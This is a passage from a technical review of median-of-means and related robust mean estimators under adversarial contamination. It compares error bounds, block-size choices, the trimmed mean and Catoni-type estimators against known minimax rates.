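| ε | Clean blocks, at least | γ | Γ | Largest δ allowed | Lowest value of the finite-variance bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 | 1 | exp(−0.25n) | 3.3σ |
| 0.1 | 83% | 1.5 | 1.2 | exp(−0.2n) | 4.5σ |
| 0.2 | 71% | 2.5 | 1.5 | exp(−0.15n) | 6.5σ |
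| 0.3 | 63% | 5 | 2 | exp(−0.1n) | 10σ |
| 0.4 | 56% | 15 | 3 | exp(−0.05n) | 22σ |
| 0.45 | 53% | 44 | 4.4 | exp(−0.025n) | 45σ |

The finite-variance proof mistakenly uses the inequality 2^(1/x) ≤ 1/x² for every x up to 1/2, where x is the fraction in step 1. The inequality is false when x is below 1/4, which affects every ε above 0.25 under the arithmetic choice. The result still holds with a slightly larger constant, because a remark in the same appendix derives the same γ from Hoeffding's inequality, using more blocks and replacing 4√e ≈ 6.6 with 3√6 ≈ 7.3.

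### The limit on δ

The last two columns of the table come from a condition on δ. The theorem sets K according to the confidence level, but K also has to be at least a·n to outnumber the outliers. Both hold only if

δ ≤ exp(−(a − 2ε)n/2).

At ε = 0.1 with the arithmetic choice, this is exp(−0.2n). For 1,000 samples, the failure probability has to be below about 10⁻⁸⁷.

Someone who wants only 95 per cent confidence can still use the theorem, because a bound that holds with higher probability also holds with lower probability. The cost is in the width of the bound. Since ln(1/δ) must be at least 0.2n, the error bound is at least

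4√e · 1.53 · √0.2 · σ ≈ 6.59 × 1.53 × 0.447σ ≈ 4.5σ,

however large n is. The n in the denominator suggests that the error shrinks with more data, but ln(1/δ) has to grow in proportion to n and cancels it. If δ stays at 0.05, the theorem applies only to datasets of 9 to 14 samples.

Laforgue and colleagues' statement that MoM handles "up to 50%" of outliers with a worse constant can therefore mean only that a finite bound exists for every ε below one half, since the bound does not approach zero when ε is fixed. They acknowledge that the guarantees stop improving when outliers make up a constant share of the data, and they call the restricted range of δ the main drawback of their extension. De Juan and Mazuelas describe the same limit in terms of sample size. They say that earlier bounds apply only while n is at most ln(2/δ)/ε and so do not describe the asymptotic bias, the part of the error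 that more data cannot remove.

Once ε reaches 25 per cent, MoM reduces to the plain median, so the upper half of the claimed range applies only to that estimator. With the arithmetic choice, each block holds a single sample for any ε above zero.

For the plain median, a direct argument gives a much smaller error bound than the theorem. If all the outliers lie above the clean data, the median of the whole sample is the value below which a fraction 0.5/(1 − ε) of the clean samples fall. By the one-sided Chebyshev inequality, this value is at most σ/√(1 − 2ε) above the mean when n is large. This bound is 1.1σ at ε = 0.1, 2.2σ at 0.4 and 3.2σ at 0.45, compared with 4.5σ, 22σ and 45σ from the theorem, so most of the growth in γ comes from the method of proof.

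The Hoeffding version in the appendix is also tighter in this respect. Its constant is larger, but it allows a larger δ, and its lowest value at ε = 0.1 is 3σ.

The problem remains even if the data are sub-Gaussian. The theorem then requires δ ≤ exp(−4an), so its bound is at least 8Γρ√a. At ε = 0.1 with the arithmetic choice, this minimum is 7.6ρ, which is worse than the 4.5σ for data with only a finite variance. The theorem's condition on δ is stricter than necessary, and an intermediate step of the proof would reduce the figure to 3.1ρ.

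### Four ways to set the number of blocks

Besides the arithmetic mean of 2ε and 1, Laforgue and colleagues consider the geometric mean √(2ε), the harmonic mean 4ε/(1 + 2ε), and the polynomial ε(5/2 − ε). The four choices compare as follows at 1 per cent contamination.

| Choice | a | Samples per block | γ | Largest δ allowed | Lowest value of the finite-variance bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
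| Arithmetic | 0.51 | 1 | 1.04 | exp(−0.245n) | 3.4σ |
| Geometric | 0.14 | 7 | 1.17 | exp(−0.061n) | 1.9σ |
| Harmonic | 0.039 | 25 | 2.17 | exp(−0.0096n) | 1.4σ |
| Polynomial | 0.025 | 40 | 6.85 | exp(−0.0025n) | 2.2σ |

Increasing a always reduces γ, which Laforgue and colleagues see as a reason to prefer the arithmetic choice. They weigh this against the range of confidence levels, which is widest on a logarithmic scale for the geometric choice.

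However, comparing γ alone is misleading. The arithmetic choice has the smallest γ in the table but the largest minimum error, because γ is multiplied by √(ln(1/δ)/n), which has to stay large for this choice. The harmonic choice has twice the γ but less than half the minimum error. For small ε, the minimum error is lowest, at roughly 14σ√ε, when a is about 4.6ε. The harmonic choice, with a close to 4ε, nearly achieves this. At 10 per cent contamination the choice matters less. The minimum errors are 4.5σ, 4.4σ and 4.7σ for the three means, and 8σ for the polynomial.

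### When nobody knows ε

All four formulas depend on ε, which is rarely known. Laforgue and colleagues point out that the bounds still hold if the user overestimates ε, but with worse factors and a different range of δ. For example, if 5 per cent of 1,000 samples are corrupted and the user plans for 10 per cent with the harmonic choice, γ rises from 2.4 to 2.8 and the lowest value of the bound rises from 3.2σ to 4.7σ.

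Underestimating ε is much more dangerous. A user who plans for 5 per cent contamination uses 182 blocks. If the real figure is 10 per cent, the 100 outliers can spoil more than half of the blocks, and the estimator then has no error bound.

*Robust estimation algorithms don't need to know the corruption level* (Jain, Orlitsky and Ravindrakumar, 2022) describes a general way to avoid guessing the contamination level. The method runs the estimator repeatedly, assuming less contamination each time. Each run gives an interval that contains the true value if the assumed level is high enough. The runs continue as long as all the intervals so far share a point, and the method returns any point from the last common overlap.

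For example, suppose the estimate is 0.5 ± 0.4 assuming 20 per cent contamination, 0.6 ± 0.3 assuming 10 per cent, and 1.5 ± 0.2 assuming 5 per cent. The first two intervals overlap between 0.3 and 0.9, but the third lies above both, so 5 per cent was too low. If the real level is at most 10 per cent, the second interval contains the true value as well as the whole overlap. Any point in the overlap is therefore off by at most 0.6, twice the margin for 10 per cent.

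Jain and colleagues proved that no method of combining the runs can guarantee a factor below 2 in general. A simpler version, which only compares the estimates in pairs, has a factor of 3. The approach resembles the one Lecué and Lerasle used to choose K for their min-max estimator.

The method requires the width of each interval, which for MoM depends on σ. Jain and colleagues show that if both σ and ε are unknown, no estimator can achieve an error proportional to σ√ε, even with a small fixed allowance added. Suppose 90 per cent of the values are 0 and 10 per cent are 21. The clean distribution may always give 0, with a tenth of the data corrupted, in which case the mean is 0 and σ = 0. Or all the data may be clean, in which case the mean is 2.1 and ε = 0. Since σ√ε is zero in both cases, the estimate would have to be very close to both 0 and 2.1.

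*Robust and efficient mean estimation* (2020) replaces the median with a weighted average of the block averages. Each block's weight is one divided by the standard deviation of its samples. A huge outlier raises both the average and the standard deviation of its block, so it adds only a limited amount to the weighted sum. To adapt to an unknown number of outliers, the method chooses the number of blocks so that the harmonic mean of the block standard deviations is close to a separate estimate of σ. It therefore also needs some prior information about the spread of the data.

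### Outliers that grow more slowly than the data

The error can still shrink to zero if the number of outliers grows more slowly than n. Laforgue and colleagues assume that it is at most C²n^α for constants C ≥ 1 and α < 1. For sub-Gaussian data, they bound the average error by

2Γρ · (4C√(a/ε)/n^((1−α)/2) + √(π/n)).

The first term reflects the accuracy of a single clean block, whose average has an error of order √(K/n) when the data are split into K blocks. With about as many blocks as outliers, this is roughly the square root of the outliers' share of the data. If there are √n outliers, the error falls as n^(−1/4).

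This rate depends on the choice of a, because the factor √(a/ε) stays bounded as ε goes to zero only for the harmonic and polynomial choices. With √n outliers and the harmonic choice, the bound falls from 2.3ρ for 10,000 samples to 0.23ρ for 100 million. With the arithmetic choice, it falls only from 5.9ρ to 5.7ρ over the same range, because the blocks still contain one sample each. Laforgue and colleagues warn against choosing a value of a much higher than 2ε for this reason.

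They call the rate optimal because their proof relies on exact binomial calculations, but de Juan and Mazuelas later proved a faster rate for sub-Gaussian data.

Simulations with √n outliers and the harmonic choice illustrate both ends of the range. In the first, the clean data are normal with mean 0 and the outliers all equal √n. The plain mean is off by 1 on average, however large n is, while MoM improves with more data. In the second, the clean data are fair coin flips, coded 0 and 1, and the outliers all equal 1. The true mean is 0.5, but the outliers are enough to push the plain median to 1. MoM does better because its blocks are large enough to have averages between 0 and 1.

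### Averages over pairs

Some learning problems define the loss on pairs of samples. In ranking, the loss depends on whether the model puts two items in the order people prefer. In metric learning, the model learns a distance that should be small between samples of the same class and large between samples of different classes. The empirical risk is then the average loss over all n(n − 1)/2 pairs. This kind of average is called a U-statistic. The sample variance is another example, since it is the average of (z − z′)²/2 over all pairs of values.

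One outlier among 100 samples appears in 99 of the 4,950 pairs, or 2 per cent. The median of U-statistics limits this effect by splitting the samples into blocks, averaging over the pairs within each block, and taking the median. An outlier still corrupts only one block, so the earlier proof applies with the same γ and Γ. However, the method does not use pairs from different blocks. With 1,000 samples in 100 blocks, it uses 4,500 of the 499,500 pairs, less than 1 per cent.

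Laforgue, Clémençon and Bertail (2019), in *On Medians of (Randomized) Pairwise Means*, had already studied this estimator on clean data. They also let the blocks overlap by drawing each one at random from the whole dataset, so the user can choose the number of blocks and their size independently. The error bound has the same order as for blocks that do not overlap.

A more flexible version draws pairs without first choosing a block of samples. The 2019 paper could not prove a good bound for it, because a standard inequality gives an error that falls only as n^(−1/4). Nong and Ledent (2026), in *On Finite-sample Concentration of Median of Incomplete U-Statistics*, proved the usual rate of n^(−1/2). They group the possible draws by which samples appear in them, then handle each group with a classical inequality for U-statistics.

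Their result is for clean data. With outliers, drawing pairs directly is a disadvantage because ten random pairs involve up to 20 different samples, while five samples form ten pairs among themselves. At 5 per cent contamination, a block of ten random pairs is clean about 36 per cent of the time, and a block of five samples about 77 per cent.

### Two samples

Comparing two groups requires pairs with one member from each. The Mann–Whitney statistic, for example, uses such pairs to estimate the probability that a random value X from one group is no larger than a random value Y from the other. The two groups have separate contamination fractions, ε_X and ε_Y.

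Laforgue and colleagues split both groups into blocks and average over every combination of an X block with a Y block. A combination is clean only if both of its blocks are. For a clean majority to be possible, (1 − ε_X)(1 − ε_Y) must exceed one half, which is the same as

ε_X + ε_Y − ε_X·ε_Y < 1/2.

The combinations share blocks, so they are not independent. The proof therefore has to use Hoeffding's inequality, and the constant in the bound rises from 6.6 to 12√3 ≈ 21. Matching each X block only with the Y block of the same number restores independence, but it uses far fewer pairs and tolerates fewer outliers. If the target is a difference between two averages, MoM can estimate each average separately, and each group then has its own limit of one half.

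| Method | Condition | Limit if both groups are equally contaminated |
|---|---|---|
| All combinations of blocks | ε_X + ε_Y − ε_X·ε_Y < 1/2 | 29% |
| Matched blocks, groups of equal size | ε_X + ε_Y < 1/2 | 25% |
| Separate MoM for each group | ε_X < 1/2 and ε_Y < 1/2 | 50% |

With 10 per cent contamination in one group and 40 per cent in the other, the first method has a guarantee but the second does not. If the contamination in the first group rises to 20 per cent, only the third method has a guarantee.

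*When OT meets MoM* (Staerman, Laforgue and colleagues, 2020) uses these methods to estimate the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the mass of one distribution must move to turn it into another. This distance equals the largest difference between the two distributions' averages of any function whose slope is at most 1, so all three methods apply. The paper's bound contains Γ with the geometric choice and restricts δ in a similar way. At a constant 1 per cent contamination, the bound never falls below 3.2 times the diameter of the region containing the clean data. Two distributions inside that region cannot be further apart than its diameter, so the bound is uninformative at this level of contamination. The main theorem instead assumes that the number of outliers grows more slowly than n.

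### The generalisation bound

For learning from pairs, Laforgue and colleagues choose the model ĝ with the lowest median of U-statistics. Suppose the loss on clean pairs lies between 0 and B, and let V be the VC dimension of the class of models, which is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. If g\* is the best model in the class, the excess risk satisfies

R(ĝ) − R(g\*) ≤ 8√2 · B · Γ · √((V(1 + ln n) + ln(1/δ))/n) with probability at least 1 − δ.

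As with the MOM minimiser, the proof has to limit the median's error for all models at once. The bound for a single U-statistic limits that error for one model, and V limits how many models the proof has to treat as different.

The theorem again requires δ ≤ exp(−4an), so the right-hand side is at least 64B√ε even with the best choice of a, which is 4ε. The excess risk cannot exceed B, so the bound is informative only if ε is below 1/4,096. At 1 per cent contamination, the bound is at least 6.4B.

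If the loss is also bounded on the outliers, plain ERM has a better guarantee. Corrupting a share ε of the samples changes about 2ε of the pairs, so with the 0-1 loss, corruption adds at most about 4ε to ERM's excess error, or 4 percentage points at 1 per cent contamination. The theorem can be useful only when outliers are very few and the loss on them may be very large.

A second theorem covers the training algorithm, which adapts Lecué and colleagues' median-block steps to pairs. It bounds the risk of the model that the algorithm converges to, which Lecué and colleagues' convergence theorem does not, and the bound has the same right-hand side as above. The theorem requires the same kind of assumptions, including bounded gradients on all pairs, even those with outliers, so it too rules out large errors only when contamination is very rare.

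### Gradient descent on contaminated pairs

In experiments, the algorithm did much better than these bounds guarantee. Laforgue and colleagues tested ranking on two public datasets, the prices of 506 houses in Boston and quality scores for 1,600 red wines. They trained on 80 per cent of each dataset after adding outliers, 2 per cent for the houses and 5 per cent for the wines, and set K with the harmonic choice. To build the outliers, they trained a model on the clean data, then placed points far out in the direction that this model ranks lowest and gave them very high labels, or the reverse.

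Laforgue and colleagues report these average test losses over 50 runs, with standard deviations.

| Dataset | Training data | Gradient descent | Median-block gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Houses | Clean | 0.35 ± 0.04 | 0.36 ± 0.05 |
| Houses | Contaminated | 0.99 ± 0.68 | 0.36 ± 0.05 |
| Wines | Clean | 0.73 ± 0.02 | 0.74 ± 0.02 |
| Wines | Contaminated | 0.92 ± 0.11 | 0.74 ± 0.02 |

Contamination nearly tripled the loss of ordinary gradient descent on the housing data but did not change the loss of the median-block version. On clean data, the median-block version used the K meant for contaminated data and did only 0.01 worse, so overestimating ε did little harm here.

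Laforgue and colleagues also tested metric learning on measurements of 150 irises from three species, with 10 per cent outliers. Over 100 runs, the median-block method came close to ordinary gradient descent on clean data, while ordinary gradient descent on contaminated data learned a much worse distance. The median-block method did slightly better with the outliers than without them. They suggest that it learns more slowly from clean data because choosing the median block discards the most informative samples.

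The outliers in the ranking tests were designed to cause very large losses, so the median easily excludes their blocks. The experiments include no outliers with ordinary losses but large gradients, which can end up in the median block.

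## The smallest error that contamination allows, 2021 to 2025

When a fixed share of the samples is corrupted, Laforgue and colleagues' error bounds stay well above zero however much data there is. Part of what remains in the bounds comes from their method of proof, but no estimator can avoid the rest. In a NeurIPS 2025 paper, De Juan and Mazuelas worked out how close MoM comes to the unavoidable minimum. MoM's error has the smallest possible order for heavy-tailed data and many symmetric distributions, but not for skewed light-tailed data.

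### Two regimes

Suppose the clean data have standard deviation σ and nothing else is known about them. Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), in *Robust multivariate mean estimation*, showed that the smallest error any estimator can guarantee under adversarial contamination is, up to a constant factor,

σ(√(log(2/δ)/n) + √ε).

The first term is sampling error, which shrinks as n grows, and the second is the asymptotic bias, which does not depend on n. The two are equal at n = log(2/δ)/ε, or about 370 samples for ε = 1 per cent and δ = 5 per cent. The expected number of corrupted samples is then log(2/δ), about four, and above that number the bias from contamination is the larger term.

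When 1 per cent of the samples are corrupted, the contamination term is 0.1σ. The sampling term is 0.19σ for 100 samples, 0.019σ for 10,000 and 0.002σ for a million. Increasing the number of samples from 10,000 to a million therefore lowers the total error only from about 0.12σ to 0.10σ. Removing three-quarters of the corrupted samples would halve the contamination term.

### Two distributions that look the same

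Lugosi and Mendelson prove that the bias is unavoidable with an attack that makes one distribution look like another. Suppose the clean values are 10σ with probability 0.5 per cent, −10σ with probability 0.5 per cent, and 0 otherwise. These values have mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Among 10,000 samples, about 50 equal 10σ. An attacker who may alter 100 samples changes every 10σ to 0.

The altered dataset looks exactly like clean data from a second distribution, which takes the value −10σ with probability 0.5 per cent and is otherwise 0, so its mean is −0.05σ. An estimator receives the same data in both cases, so it gives the same answer and is off by at least 0.025σ in at least one of them. More data do not help, because the number of samples that the attacker may alter grows in proportion to the size of the dataset.

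Lugosi and Mendelson state the whole gap between the two means as the lower bound. The constant should be half as large, because an estimator that returns the midpoint is off by only half the gap, but the order is the same. An appendix to *Finite-sample properties of the trimmed mean* (Oliveira, Orenstein and Rico, 2025) gives a version of the bound that includes the factor of one half.

The error is of order √ε because a value that occurs with probability ε can be as large as σ/√ε without pushing the standard deviation above σ. Hiding that value shifts the mean by ε × σ/√ε = σ√ε. If the data have a finite moment of order p, the same reasoning gives a shift of order ε^(1 − 1/p). Sub-Gaussian data have few values beyond about σ√log(1/ε), so the shift is at most of order σε√log(1/ε). If the data are known to be normal, the attacker cannot hide a tail without distorting the distribution's shape,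 and the unavoidable bias falls to order σε.

### Moving the median by ranks

De Juan and Mazuelas bound MoM's error by counting how many places an attacker can move the median.

1. Compute the K block averages before the attack. They are independent, because all the samples are still clean.
2. The attacker alters at most εn samples and therefore at most εn block averages. The median after the attack lies between the clean averages ranked K/2 − εn and K/2 + εn.
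3. As shares of the K blocks, these ranks are 1/2 − εm and 1/2 + εm. By Hoeffding's inequality, sampling error adds at most √(log(2/δ)/(2K)) on either side, with probability 1 − δ.

The error is therefore no larger than the distance from μ to a quantile of a clean block average, at the level

1/2 ± (εm + √(log(2/δ)/(2K))),

whichever side is further away. K must be greater than 2εn, and large enough to keep the levels between 0 and 1.

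The argument uses only the averages of the data before the attack, so it avoids the loss of independence that adversarial contamination causes.

For example, suppose 1 per cent of 100,000 samples are contaminated. With 2,500 blocks of 40, the attacker can move the median from rank 1,250 to anywhere between ranks 250 and 2,250, which are the 10th and 90th percentiles of the clean averages. For normal data, the 90th percentile of an average of 40 samples is 0.20σ above the mean. With 10,000 blocks of 10, the attacker can move the median only between the 40th and 60th percentiles, and the error is at most 0.08σ, apart from sampling error.

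### The bound for heavy tails

Nobody knows these quantiles in general, but Chebyshev's inequality limits them. If the variance is finite, the quantile of a block average at level 1/2 + x is at most

σ/√(m(1/2 − x))

above the mean.

Let b = K/(εn) be the number of blocks per corrupted sample. Blocks then contain m = 1/(bε) samples, and the attack contributes εm = 1/b to x. For large n, where sampling error is negligible, the error is at most

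σ√ε · √(b/(1/2 − 1/b)).

At b = 2.5 this is 5σ√ε, or 0.5σ at 1 per cent contamination. Since the lower bound is also of order σ√ε, MoM is minimax optimal for distributions with finite variance.

The full theorem sets K to the larger of bεn and log(2/δ)/(1/2 − 1/b)², rounded up, with b above 2 and no more than 2.5. For ε up to 0.4, it gives

|MoM − μ| ≤ C·σ(√(log(2/δ)/n) + √ε) with probability at least 1 − δ,

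where C grows as (1/2 − 1/b)^(−3/2) when b approaches 2. Laforgue and colleagues' inflation factor grows with the same power of the clean blocks' lead. The formula in de Juan and Mazuelas' proof gives a C of about 135 at b = 2.5 and about 1,040 at b = 2.1.

These constants make the bound look worse than it is. The power of −3/2 comes from the case where the confidence level determines K. When contamination determines K, the proof gives a constant that is about 18 at b = 2.5 and grows only as (1/2 − 1/b)^(−1/2). Most of the difference between 18 and the 5 above comes from rounding the block size and leaving room for sampling error.

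Unlike the 2021 theorem, this one holds at a fixed confidence level for arbitrarily large datasets. With b = 2.5, 95 per cent confidence requires at least 369 samples. At 1 per cent contamination, the rule uses 369 blocks for up to about 15,000 samples. For larger datasets, the number of blocks is 2.5 per cent of n.

The upper limit of 2.5 on b keeps K from exceeding n for any ε up to 0.4. Lower contamination allows more blocks. The large-sample expression is smallest at b = 4, where it equals 4σ√ε.

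*Adaptive Robust Estimator for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) objects to MoM partly because K/2 well-placed samples can make it break down. If the number of blocks is K = 2.5εn, however, the attacker can spoil at most 40 per cent of them.

The same choice of K works when the variance is infinite. Suppose only the moment of order 1 + r is finite, for some r between 0 and 1, and let v be the expected value of |X − μ|^(1+r). An inequality of von Bahr and Esseen replaces the usual formula for the variance of an average, and the bias is of order v^(1/(1+r)) · ε^(r/(1+r)), which is again the best possible order. With ε = 1 per cent, the factor ε^(r/(1+r)) is 0.22 for r = 0.5. For r = 0.1 it is 0.66, so the guarantee still holds but is weak.

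### Less bias for better-behaved data

MoM can achieve an error smaller than √ε only if the median of the block averages is close to their mean. *Uniform bounds for robust mean estimators* (Minsker, 2018) describes the near-symmetry of averages as the principle behind the method.

De Juan and Mazuelas measure the remaining asymmetry with the Berry–Esseen theorem, which limits how far the distribution of an average can be from a normal one. For sub-exponential data, whose tails are no heavier than those of an exponential distribution, they bound the error by a constant times

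σ(√(log(2/δ)/n) + ε√m + 1/m).

The term ε√m comes from the attack. Shifting the median by a share εm of the ranks moves it by about εm standard deviations of a block average, where one standard deviation is σ/√m. Smaller blocks reduce this term. The term 1/m is the gap between the median and the mean of a block average, and larger blocks reduce it. The two terms are equal when m = ε^(−2/3), and both are then of order ε^(2/3).

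If the data are sub-Gaussian and their first s moments match those of a normal distribution, the gap shrinks to m^(−s/2). The best block size is then ε^(−2/(s+1)), and the bias is of order ε^(s/(s+1)), which approaches ε as s grows.

For some symmetric distributions the gap is zero at every block size, so the blocks can stay small. The theorem for this class also requires the quantiles of a block average to grow at most linearly near the median. Normal distributions satisfy this condition, as do Student's t distributions with finite variance, despite their heavy tails. A fair coin with values −σ and σ violates it, so with one sample per block, even a small excess of corrupted values on one side moves the median from the centre to σ or −σ.

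| Clean data | Order of MoM's bias | At ε = 1% | Samples per block at ε = 1% | Best order known for any estimator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite moment of order 1 + r, infinite variance | ε^(r/(1+r)) | 0.22 for r = 0.5 | 40 | Same |
| Finite variance | √ε | 0.1σ | 40 | Same |
| Sub-exponential | ε^(2/3) | 0.046σ | 22 | ε·log(1/ε) |
| Sub-Gaussian, first s moments match a normal distribution's | ε^(s/(s+1)) | 0.032σ for s = 3 | 10 | ε√log(1/ε) |
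| Symmetric, with the condition on quantiles | ε | 0.01σ | Any fixed number | Same |

On sub-Gaussian data in general, the error of median-of-means (MoM) is of order ε^(2/3), which is 0.046σ at 1 per cent contamination. The corresponding value is 0.021σ for the trimmed mean, which discards the largest and smallest values and averages the rest. Both figures leave out constants.

The improved theorems also cover fewer cases. The theorem for sub-exponential data applies only when contamination is below an unspecified level. With K = ε^(2/3)·n, its stated range of δ includes 95 per cent confidence only with more than about 290,000 samples, although an intermediate step of the proof needs fewer when ε is not tiny. The theorem for symmetric data requires ε < 1/6 with single-sample blocks and ε < 1/30 with blocks of five.

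### Skewness as the obstacle

De Juan and Mazuelas prove that the worst-case bias for sub-exponential data is at least of order ε^(2/3) for every choice of K.

- If blocks are larger than ε^(−2/3), the attacker picks εn samples at random and makes them enormous. With constant probability, at least a fixed fraction of the εn samples spoil different blocks in the lower half of the ranking. This moves the median up by an amount of order σε√m, which is more than σε^(2/3).
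- If blocks are smaller than that, they use an exponential distribution with its sign reversed. The median of a block average is then off by about σ/(3m) before anyone tampers with the data, and this is again at least of order σε^(2/3).

Small blocks fail when the distribution is skewed, and large blocks fail because each corrupted sample spoils too many good ones. Symmetry removes only the first problem, so the right block size depends on the distribution.

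The following table applies the rank argument at 1 per cent contamination. It assumes that the attacker knows the blocks and that the samples are large enough to ignore sampling error. The exponential distribution has a mean and standard deviation both equal to σ.

| Samples per block | Percentiles the attacker can reach | Largest error, normal data | Largest error, exponential data |
|---|---|---|---|
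| 1 | 49th to 51st | 0.03σ | 0.33σ |
| 5 | 45th to 55th | 0.06σ | 0.12σ |
| 10 | 40th to 60th | 0.08σ | 0.11σ |
| 20 | 30th to 70th | 0.12σ | 0.13σ |
| 40 | 10th to 90th | 0.20σ | 0.21σ |

The best block size is one for normal data and about ten for exponential data. Blocks of one give the largest error in the table when the data are exponential. At the best block size, the actual errors are a little over twice the orders of 0.01σ and 0.046σ in the previous table.

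### The cost of a cautious choice of K

The theorem for finite variance gives a block size of 40 at 1 per cent contamination with b = 2.5. Blocks of this size protect against the worst heavy-tailed distribution, but on normal data they allow an error eight times as large as the plain median does.

De Juan and Mazuelas prove a matching lower bound. With K chosen in this way, an attack can cause an error of order σ√ε on any distribution with a finite third moment, if ε is small enough. Better-behaved data therefore do not reduce the order of the bias.

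The attack in their proof makes randomly chosen samples enormous and requires no knowledge of the data. On normal data, 1 per cent of random outliers spoil about a third of the blocks of 40 samples. The median of all the block means is then the 75th percentile of the clean ones, about 0.105σ too high. The same outliers move the plain median by only 0.013σ.

For a model's losses, the cautious choice is still hard to avoid, because losses are rarely symmetric and an attacker may have corrupted the data the user would need to judge their shape. A user who wrongly assumes symmetry and uses tiny blocks gets the 0.33σ error in the first row of the table, and most of that error would occur even without an attack.

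Minsker had already replaced the median of the block averages with a smoother centre, which treats small deviations as an average would and limits the influence of large ones. With one sample per block and a wide enough limit, the estimator becomes Catoni's, and with large blocks and a narrow limit it closely resembles MoM. On clean data with a finite third moment, one setting gives sub-Gaussian bounds over a wide range of confidence levels, so adding blocks for robustness doesn't have to widen the error bound at ordinary confidence levels. The user has to choose the limit, but Minsker shows that a range of values often works.

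### Experiments on simulated data

De Juan and Mazuelas tested how the error grows with ε. In each run they drew clean samples, removed the εn largest, and replaced them with copies of the smallest value in the dataset. They plotted the 95th percentile of the error across runs against ε on logarithmic scales, where the slope shows the order of the bias.

| Clean data | Samples per run | Blocks | Order of the error |
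|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto, finite variance | 1 million | 3εn | √ε |
| Pareto, infinite variance | 1 million | 3εn | ε^(r/(1+r)) |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom | Not stated | n/5 | ε |
| Half-normal | 10 million | 4ε^i·n, for several values of i | ε^(2/3) at best |

A Pareto distribution has a long tail on one side, and a half-normal distribution describes the absolute values of normal data centred at zero. The slopes agreed with the theory in all four cases. The half-normal result goes slightly beyond the theory, because the proved lower bound uses an exponential distribution. It suggests that even sub-Gaussian tails do not help if the data are skewed.

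On the Student's t data, the trimmed mean's error seemed to fall more slowly than MoM's as ε decreased. De Juan and Mazuelas suggest that the trimmed mean may be suboptimal for symmetric data of this kind, for which nobody had characterised its error.

The Pareto experiments used b = 3, although the theorems they illustrate require b to be at most 2.5. This is harmless at low contamination, where K stays well below n. Testing only one attack is a bigger limitation. De Juan and Mazuelas point out that other attacks may cause larger errors, though not of a higher order, since the measured errors already grow as fast as the upper bounds.

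### The trimmed mean

Lugosi and Mendelson's version of the trimmed mean splits the data in half. The first half provides a lower and an upper cut-off. The estimator then averages the second half, after moving any value outside the cut-offs to the nearer one. If each half has N samples, the share of values beyond each cut-off is

8ε + 12·log(4/δ)/N.

For 10,000 samples, 1 per cent contamination and 95 per cent confidence, this places the cut-offs about 9 per cent in from each end of the sorted data. Corrupted samples between the cut-offs can do only limited damage, because none lies further out than a moderately rare clean value.

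Oliveira and colleagues analyse the classical version, which needs no split. It sorts the data, discards the k smallest and k largest values, and averages the rest, with

k = εn + log(4/δ),

where both terms are whole numbers after rounding. In the same example, k is 105. Their proof also works by ranks. Altering εn samples moves each remaining value by at most εn places, so the trimmed mean of the corrupted data lies between two trimmed means of the clean data. One of these discards up to 2εn more values at the top than at the bottom, and the other does the reverse.

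With a single choice of k, this version's error has the best possible order, whichever moment of order above 1 is finite. Oliveira and colleagues say they know of no other estimator of a single mean with this property. The result fills a gap in de Juan and Mazuelas' comparison, which lists the trimmed mean's bias under infinite variance as unknown. The user has to supply ε and δ but doesn't have to know how heavy the tails are.

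By the rank argument, the trimmed mean's largest error is 0.05σ on normal data and 0.08σ on exponential data when n is large, ε is 1 per cent and the estimator discards 1 per cent of the values at each end. No single MoM block size in the table above does as well on both. MoM beats the trimmed mean on normal data only with very small blocks, which are a poor choice for skewed data.

The trimmed mean's advantage over MoM on skewed data is modest at this level of contamination, where ε^(2/3) and ε·log(1/ε) are both about 0.046, but it grows as contamination falls. At 0.01 per cent contamination, the largest error on exponential data is about 0.0017σ for the trimmed mean and 0.0052σ for MoM, even with its best block size of around 190.

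### Catoni-type estimators

*Minimax M-estimation under Adversarial Contamination* (Bhatt, Fang and colleagues, 2022) adapts Catoni's estimator to adversarial contamination. Catoni's original estimator damps large deviations with a function that grows only logarithmically but without limit, so one sufficiently extreme sample can still move the estimate arbitrarily far. Bhatt and colleagues cap the function's magnitude at log 2, about 0.69, so altering one sample changes the sum of the damped deviations by at most twice that amount.

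Their estimator also achieves the best order for both finite and infinite variance. But like the original, it needs an upper bound on the variance, or on the moment of order 1 + r if the variance is infinite.

| | MoM | Trimmed mean | Capped Catoni estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias, finite variance | √ε | √ε | √ε |
| Bias, infinite variance | ε^(r/(1+r)) | ε^(r/(1+r)) | ε^(r/(1+r)) |
| Bias, sub-Gaussian data | ε^(2/3) | ε√log(1/ε) | Not established |
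| Bias, normal data | ε, with small blocks | ε√log(1/ε) | Not established |
| Contamination covered by a theorem | Up to 40% | Under 6.25% with split data; any level below 50% without, for large n | Under 36%, less if the variance is infinite |
| What the user must supply | ε, δ and the type of distribution | ε and δ | ε, δ and a bound on the variance or moment |

De Juan and Mazuelas give 13 per cent as the contamination limit for the trimmed mean, while Bhatt and colleagues give 1/16, or 6.25 per cent, for the same theorem. The lower figure is correct for the split version, because the share beyond each cut-off is at least 8ε and must stay below one half. Trimming itself can tolerate more contamination than either figure. Bhatt and colleagues note that the original work did not try to relax the requirement as much as possible, and Oliveira and colleagues' theorem covers any ε below one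 half once n is large enough, with a constant that grows as ε approaches one half. MoM's 40 per cent limit is therefore no longer an advantage over the trimmed mean.

The median-of-means (MoM) estimator still tolerates more contamination than the Catoni-type estimator when the variance is infinite. The Catoni-type estimator's contamination limit falls from 36 per cent at finite variance to 26 per cent for r = 0.5, 16 per cent for r = 0.1 and 7 per cent for r = 0.001. Bhatt and colleagues write in their abstract that the tolerance of "any estimator" must fall in this way. The MoM theorem contradicts this, since it covers 40 per cent contamination for every r, although its error bound is too large to be of much use when r is very small.

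All three methods take ε as an input. If only a loose upper bound on ε is known, Bhatt and colleagues use Jain and colleagues' method of overlapping intervals, dividing the assumed contamination by four at each step. The resulting bias is of order √ε, where ε is the true contamination.

### Correcting a poor first estimate

One way to avoid MoM's problem with skewness is to use the median only as a starting point. *Improved Concentration for Mean Estimators via Shrinkage* (2025) uses a rough estimate of the mean to reweight the samples. The rough estimate must come from separate data, which may also be contaminated. For a wide class of weights, the resulting estimator has optimal error bounds under adversarial contamination even when the mean and median of the clean distribution are far apart. The plain median is accurate enough to start from because its distance from the mean stays bounded,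 with high probability, for any ε below one half.

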